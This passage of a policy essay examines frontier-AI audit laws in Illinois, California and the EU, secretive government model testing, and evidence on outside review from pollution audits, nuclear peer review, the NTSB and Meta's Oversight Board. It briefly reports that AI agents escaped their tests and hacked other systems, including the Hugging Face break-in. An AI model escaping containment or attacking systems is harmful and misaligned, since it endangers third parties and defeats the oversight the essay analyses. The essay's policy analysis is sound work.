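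Illinois has gone further than the other two by requiring outside review. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The act requires major frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). It will be a better test of compulsory review than SB 53, especially for developers that have seldom sought outside review.

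Two California bills mainly regulate auditors, although StateScoop refers to "new audit requirements" in describing them. SB 813 sets up a system for designating organisations that can assess AI models. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that AB 1405 requires the state to create an auditor registry by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from covered work after that. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia. In the same session, California did require operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits.

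Under the California laws, a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If that law is SB 53, the auditor would largely be checking whether a developer had followed a framework it wrote itself. Such audits would catch broken promises, but they would not lead developers to promise more, because a company could pass easily with a modest framework and would have more ways to fail with an ambitious one.

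The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would make frontier developers embed outside evaluators in their development processes, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants those tools to include a duty to fix the deficiencies that testers find.

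The Business Software Alliance opposed the two California bills because separate state rules could add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. This would be a real problem if Illinois, California and Congress each required a different audit of the same model. Legislators could reduce it by accepting one another's audits, much as SB 53 already allows California to accept equivalent federal incident rules.

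A shortage of qualified and independent auditors may be harder to solve. If several laws required audits soon, developers might have to hire firms that know more about compliance than about models. Requiring audits of only a few of the largest developers at first would leave time to train more auditors.

### European duties and the research exemption

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators.

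The accompanying Code of Practice is a voluntary document that companies can sign and then use to show that they are complying with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, in addition to doing their own testing. They may skip the independent evaluation if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one whose risks they have already assessed as acceptable, or if they search early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, since a minor update may need no new test and qualified evaluators may be unavailable. But the first depends heavily on the developer's own judgement, and a shortage of evaluators could make the second common. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

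The Code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three levels. At the lowest, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internal workings, and the highest adds full access and comprehensive information about how the company built it. They think even the lowest level could correspond to what the Code calls "best practice".

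They also note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released the model in September 2025, after it had signed the Code and the European duties had begun. Brief evaluations therefore continued under the new rules, at least before the Commission could impose penalties. This one case cannot show that the Code had no effect, because Anthropic might have allowed even less time without it.

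Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

Even a fine of that size might not delay a launch. In the earlier example, postponing a major launch cost 500, and the developer's own benefit and reputation were worth at most 55. Assuming one euro equals one dollar, the developer would prefer to wait only if it thought the chance of a 900 fine was about one in two or higher. The power to take a model off the European market could be a stronger deterrent, because it threatens the revenue the company wanted from the launch.

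The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Euronews had reported in October that the Commission was asking the two companies how they contained and tested their models. Neither report shows that either company broke the Act.

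Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and the agents were taking part in tests. At least one of OpenAI's models was also unreleased. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could do little about a dangerous experiment until the developer launched the model.

The companies' argument is weaker for models already on sale. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the attackers, alongside "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already available. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks that may come from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions either, though the companies could reply that this refers to deliberate trials and that they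 had meant to keep their agents off the internet. The Commission probably has the better case on released models, but not on unreleased ones.

California's incident rules have a similar gap. In both places, the law covers finished products more clearly than models in training or testing, even though the summer's worst incidents began at those stages.

### Government testing in Washington and London

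The White House tests advanced new American AI models for cyber risks through a process that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* describes as "voluntary". The White House has refused to disclose much detail about the process, so developers, Congress and allied governments struggle to judge whether the tests are rigorous or fair.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom-of-information law and then sued for it. In September 2026 the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest redacted, though the pages showed that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Marcus regards the process as regulation in disguise, because it evaluates which models companies may release.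 That may be true, but it depends on what happens to a developer that refuses or fails the tests, which the government has not published.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of hacking tests could help developers train models to pass them. The government could still publish who runs the tests, how long they take, and whether it can ask a company to delay a release. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether the review is voluntary or binding, though a developer that wants federal contracts may comply either way.

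Britain's AI Security Institute still depends on developers' consent for early access. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued for statutory powers. A legal right of access would matter most with developers that have something to hide, because they have the strongest reason to refuse a voluntary test. It could also guarantee more than the few days the institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

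Legal powers could reduce the cooperation the institute now receives. Company engineers might be less frank if its testers could start enforcement proceedings. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the institute a right of access and leaving penalties to another body. A developer might also launch later in Britain, or not launch there, because of these powers. That would protect British users from the product but not from an accident in an American laboratory.

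### What developers did before and after

The five best-known American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all had safety frameworks before January 2026, so none published its first one because SB 53 required it. The law more plausibly contributed to the fuller versions that the Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026.

The clearest example of a change attributable to the law is the separate framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. It would have had no reason to write one otherwise. Anthropic kept its older safety policy as a voluntary one. A company that separates its promises in this way may be able to prevent the attorney general from enforcing any that are outside the compliance framework.

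Outside evaluation also began before the legal duties did, but the timing of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* more strongly suggests a link to them. METR began assessing four developers about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. It examined the dangers of agents used internally, a subject on which large developers now had to send summaries to the state. The four developers may have been more willing to take part because they had to consider this risk anyway. But SB 53 did not require them to give METR access, and METR had been piloting risk assessments for other reasons.

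Hugging Face's announcement prompted the public disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026, so they are poor evidence of the reporting duty's effect. Developers may have sent California useful confidential reports about other incidents. The first annual totals, due in 2027, will show how many incident reports the state reviewed, but they will be anonymous, so readers cannot use them to compare one company's record before and after the law.

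Other causes make all these comparisons difficult. Models became much more capable during the same months, the break-ins alarmed the companies' own staff, and Anthropic and OpenAI made competing pledges. OpenAI announced its four embedded evaluators on the day California sued it. The programme took weeks to negotiate, so the suit cannot have prompted it, but Bonta's investigation, public since September, might have contributed. Companies also prepare for laws before they apply, so a comparison that starts when a duty begins will miss some of its effect.

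There is no good comparison group either, because the leading American developers face roughly the same laws. Chinese developers publish far fewer safety results, but they differ in too many other ways to be a useful comparison for judging SB 53's effect. The Illinois audits may allow a better test. If a developer that had never accepted a company-wide review began one only when Illinois required it, while its rivals' existing reviews changed little, the law would be the most likely cause.

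The influence of voluntary practice on the law is much easier to establish. In SB 53, the California legislature wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the law an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. Other duties and proposals also resemble what some companies were already doing or had promised to do.

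| Voluntary practice | Legal or proposed version | What compulsion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer must follow it, and in California must justify material changes |
| Publishing a system card with each model | SB 53's transparency report, which may form part of a system card | The developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
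| Inviting outside tests of new models | The EU Code of Practice | Signatories need an accepted reason to go without |
| Monitoring models during training | OpenAI's proposed addition to SB 53 | Rivals would have to do it too |
| Admitting embedded evaluators | The proposed FRONTIER Act | A developer could no longer simply refuse them |

This supports the claim by defenders of voluntary review that it prepares the way for legislation. Legislators found it easier to require a document that already existed than to invent one. But the documents they required can still have the same weaknesses as the voluntary ones. SB 53 allows a company to keep a framework as weak as most of those that Stelling and colleagues scored, as long as the framework covers the required subjects and the company does what it promised.

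SB 53 also does not stop a developer from weakening a pledge to pause, as four had done by July 2026. A developer that makes such a change to its legal framework must now publish a justification, which was often missing before, but it does not have to restore the pledge if the justification is poor.

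## Evidence from other industries

There is no good comparison between reviewed and unreviewed frontier AI companies, but other industries have worked with outside auditors, peer reviewers and accident investigators for decades. In a few of these industries, researchers have measured pollution, or someone has tracked which recommendations the recipients adopted.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and recommends improvements. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At the lower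 prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. From 473 plants around two large cities, they picked about half at random for the new system. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants, and a central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the repeat readings.

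Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year also reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change.

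About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system than in the others. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

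Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because of how the regulator punished violations. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases, but it rarely imposed its harshest measures on plants slightly over the limit, so a moderately dirty plant had little to fear from an honest audit.

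Both groups of plants had to submit audits and faced the same regulator with the same powers, so comparing them isolates the effect of making auditors independent and checking their work. The experiment does not compare binding audits with voluntary ones, so it can't show what plants would have done with honest advice they were free to ignore, though the inaction of the moderately dirty plants is a discouraging sign.

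The study also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Paying auditors from a central pool might have achieved little alone, because a plant could still have bribed its auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately.

Like the Gujarat plants, frontier developers usually choose their own reviewers, as the White House Accord allows. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a reviewer's accreditation, much like the engineers who repeated the readings in its checking role. Two competent laboratories can measure the sulphur dioxide from a boiler and get similar answers, but evaluators who disagree about whether a model is scheming may have no accepted test to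 settle it. A bonus for accuracy would therefore be hard to calculate.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry tried common standards without outside checks or real penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all members to take part.

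Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They called for a programme to reduce waste, for instance, but set no target for the reduction. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the end of the 1990s the association had not expelled a member for falling short.

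*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared chemical firms that belonged to Responsible Care, the industry association's voluntary programme, with firms that did not. Federal law already required factories to report their toxic releases, so the study did not have to rely on the association's figures. It covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members at any given time after the programme began, and members tended to be dirtier than their competitors to start with.

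From 1990 to 1996, the members improved more slowly than the non-members, by about 0.05 standard deviations a year. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the relatively few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is uncertain whether members did worse. Neither test showed any sign that they did better.

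The comparison with non-members makes this study especially useful. Toxic emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so someone who looked only at members could easily have credited Responsible Care with a large improvement. After 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. The gap is smaller when individual facilities are compared, with a rise of about 6 points for members and 13 for non-members.

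King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports Lenox's view that the industry had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The codes covered more than toxic releases, and members may have made more progress on worker safety or emergency planning.

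The old codes had asked for self-assessment for more than a decade. By 2002 the industry had replaced them and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping Responsible Care to achieve its promise. King is not a neutral source on his own research, but if the report was right, two academics with no authority over the industry helped to change its rules.

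AI safety frameworks have much in common with the original codes, since developers set their own thresholds and largely judge their own progress. They differ mainly in the data available to test them. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals every year. Frontier developers don't have to publish any comparable measure of risk, so an ineffective AI programme could look successful for much longer.

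### Peer review of nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry's private reviewers have much stronger backing. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff, some from other utilities, to examine each plant and recommend improvements. INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant, and it keeps its evaluations confidential.

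The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants, can do both. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its own assessment of a member, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The utilities' insurer can also take INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a utility that ignores INPO's advice may pay more for insurance even if it has broken no rule.

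INPO made only two disclosures in about 20 years. This could be because the threat of disclosure was so effective that INPO seldom had to carry it out, which is how Ayres and Braithwaite expect heavy sanctions to work, or because INPO was reluctant to expose the companies that fund it.

The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in a 1994 book that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His case study had no comparison group, because every utility that runs a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO. Federal regulation also became tighter after Three Mile Island, which makes INPO's own effect hard to isolate.

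Accident numbers can't settle the question either, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose 100 reactors each had a 1-in-2,000 chance of a serious accident every year, and INPO cut that to 1 in 4,000. The chance of 20 years without a serious accident would rise from about 37% to 61%, so such a record would be fairly likely even if INPO had achieved nothing. The evidence that its advice improved safety is therefore weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, though the account of why utilities listened is plausible.

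A disaster at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them, which is why Rees called the book *Hostages of Each Other*. A disaster caused by one company's model could likewise turn the public against AI. But regulation limited economic competition between nuclear utilities, which made it easier for them to share what they had learned. Frontier developers compete fiercely, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence partly to keep it from rivals.

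The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is in some ways a better model for METR's team at Anthropic than the bank examiners in Amodei's comparison, because INPO and METR are both private bodies that can only advise. However, INPO can report a bad evaluation to an agency with the power to close the plant.

### Accident investigators' recommendations

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but it publishes them and tracks the responses. The transport secretary must respond within 90 days, while private companies have no such duty. The NTSB closes a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient has carried it out, and as unacceptable when the agency gives up on getting a satisfactory response. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists the recommendations to the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard that ended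 in refusal that year, so members of Congress can take them up themselves.

The NTSB issued 131 recommendations in 2025, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. It closed 67 as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable that year, an acceptance rate of 88%. The 67 are not a share of the 131, because many of the closures concerned recommendations from earlier years and the NTSB counts a closure once for each recipient. The official rates in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) are slightly lower, between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008.

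These figures are high for non-binding advice, but a rate based on closed recommendations leaves out those still open. Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only 5 of 81 NTSB recommendations. If an agency adopted 5 of 81 recommendations, formally refused one and left 75 open, its acceptance rate on closed recommendations would be 83%, although it had acted on only 6% of the advice.

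The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft, has a better record than the railroad agency. *Up in the Air*, by the Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism, found that the NTSB had sent the FAA 1,396 recommendations since 2000. Nearly 25% were either closed after the NTSB judged the FAA's response unacceptable or replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. The share that the FAA refused must be lower, because the NTSB can replace a recommendation for other reasons. Both agencies belong to the Department of Transportation and have the same duty to reply, so that duty cannot explain why their records differ so much.

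Industry and regulators can refuse a recommendation for decades. After a head-on collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began calling for systems that stop trains automatically. Railroads objected to the cost, and regulators did not require the technology. In 2008 a commuter train driver in California missed a red signal, and the resulting collision killed 25 people. Congress then made the systems compulsory on the main routes, and the railroads finished installing them at the end of 2020. Because the NTSB had kept recommending the systems, legislators probably had a remedy ready, but it took a law to get the trains equipped.

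A regulator can be right to refuse a recommendation for years. The NTSB has urged the FAA since 1990 to require child seats for passengers under two, who may travel on an adult's lap. The FAA declined, arguing that some families would drive to avoid buying an extra ticket and that driving is far more dangerous than flying. If the FAA is right, adopting the recommendation would increase deaths. A count of accepted recommendations does not distinguish this kind of refusal from one made to save money. The NTSB's 2008 page *Status Definitions* states that the agency did no formal cost-benefit studies of its recommendations.

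Officials can act faster when a recommendation is urgent. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. In March the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the crowded airspace, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB made 50 recommendations when it finished its investigation in January 2026. That July its chairwoman was still pressing for action on the open ones (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

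Adopting a recommendation may also require very little change. After an anchor damaged an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB recommended that the federal pipeline regulator publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. The regulator published the bulletin, which was also non-binding, in March 2025, and the NTSB listed the recommendation as adopted. An emergency agency in Ohio satisfied another recommendation by rewriting its plans, though the agency has no legal power to make responders follow them.

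The acceptance rate also leaves out changes that investigators obtain before they issue any recommendation. After a derailment near Boston, they stressed the benefits of cameras on streetcars, and the transit authority began installing them throughout its fleet. Philadelphia's transit agency worked with investigators after a collision and cut the speed at which trains approach the end of the line from 15 to 5 miles an hour. The NTSB counted 356 safety actions of this kind in 2025, nearly three times the number of new recommendations it issued.

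Like METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face break-in, the NTSB can explain what went wrong but cannot require a fix. However, the NTSB investigates under a legal mandate and decides for itself what to examine, whereas METR and Redwood worked within limits they had agreed with OpenAI.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which is also a frontier developer, created the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Board's rulings on whether a particular post should stay up or come down are binding, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta may reject these recommendations but has promised to reply publicly within 60 days. Even the rulings are binding only because Meta agreed to obey them, so they are not legally binding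 in the way that rules in California or the EU are.

The Board's own count is the most favorable. *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a blog post about the Board's December 2025 report, says that Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. A response can be a refusal, so that figure does not show how many Meta implemented.

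In the appendix to the same report, Meta marks 21 of 89 recommendations (24%) as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and 2 as needing no further updates. This is compatible with the Board's 75%, because the appendix may omit recommendations that Meta finished in earlier years. If Meta also completed the in-progress and long-term recommendations, the share would rise to 98%.

Meta assigns these statuses itself. Under the definitions in Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, it can mark a recommendation "complete" after implementing only part of it. The Board publishes its own total, but it must rely on Meta for much of the evidence about internal systems. The NTSB, by contrast, decides for itself whether the response to its recommendations was good enough.

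Two of Meta's replies show that it can be hard to judge from outside how difficult a recommendation is for a company to adopt. In May 2026 Meta refused to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content, which would have been a substantial job. In June 2025 it had promised to assess the feasibility of removing the word "transgenderism" from its hateful conduct policy, but a year later its public list still showed the request as under assessment. Deleting a word takes no engineering, so the obstacle was presumably disagreement or fear of a political reaction. Under the decision rule described earlier, such objections count against adopting a change, so a company may resist a change that looks easy to a reviewer.

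Measured effects on users are better evidence than the reported status of a recommendation. Turner reports that Meta followed the Oversight Board's guidance on telling users when it had removed content after a government complaint. Over one year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. After a Board decision about Iranian protests, Instagram posts containing a slogan against the country's supreme leader increased by 29%. Events in Iran might have caused some of that increase, but the increase suggests that the decision affected more than the single post in the case.

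The Board's binding rulings and its recommendations require very different things of Meta, so comparing them does not show that binding decisions work better. Restoring a post takes Meta almost no effort, whereas changing a policy can affect billions of posts. Meta might never have agreed to make the recommendations binding, or might have agreed only if the Board had a much narrower remit.

Most reviewers of frontier AI, like Meta's Oversight Board, have their role because the company agreed to it. But compliance with their recommendations is harder to check. Anyone can look up whether a post is back on Instagram, but outsiders can't see whether a developer has extended its monitoring to more of its agents. A developer could still give an outside panel a similarly narrow binding power, such as the power to decide disputes over redactions.

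### Features that accompany high uptake

The percentages from these cases can't be used to rank them. The NTSB's 88% leaves out open recommendations, and the Board's 75% may include partial changes. The 14% response rate in the Belfer Center study comes from a much stricter rule, under which the NTSB's rate would probably be far lower. It is more useful to look at which features were present when companies or agencies acted, and how good the evidence for each is.

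| Feature | Where it was present | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers whom the company neither chooses nor pays, and whose work others check | Gujarat | An experiment, which tested these changes as a package |
| An authority that can punish inaction | Gujarat, nuclear power | Comparison only |
| A public reply to each recommendation | NTSB, Oversight Board | Comparison only, and the railroad regulator's record is a counterexample |
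| A change that costs the recipient little | Some NTSB and Oversight Board recommendations | Comparison only |
| Results that outsiders can measure | Gujarat, chemical industry | Comparison only, apart from the repeat readings in Gujarat's package |

The experiment strongly supports the first feature. Independent, well-checked auditors told the truth more often, and the plants they audited then polluted less. But the drop in pollution probably also depended on the regulator, which was present in both groups.

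The case for backing self-regulation with an authority rests mainly on the contrast between nuclear power and chemicals. King and Lenox draw this contrast and conclude that self-regulation may need explicit penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. But the nuclear industry also had far fewer companies and less competition, and either could explain why its members cooperated. Evidence from Gujarat adds some support, since the plants that cut pollution most were those most likely to face harsh penalties. However, the researchers did not vary the penalties, and the dirtiest plants may have had the cheapest improvements left to make.

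The evidence that public replies help is weaker. Such replies make refusals visible and give reporters and legislators something to follow up, as the counts of the railroad regulator's inaction show. But none of the five cases compares the same recipient with and without a duty to reply, so nobody knows how many NTSB recommendations would have succeeded without that duty. The railroad example also suggests that an agency can tolerate the embarrassment of inaction for a long time.

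Nobody randomly assigned binding and voluntary recommendations in any of the five cases. Automatic train braking comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because Congress eventually required what the NTSB had long advised. This is persuasive evidence for one expensive safety measure, but Congress acted after a fatal crash that would have increased the pressure on railroads even without a new law.
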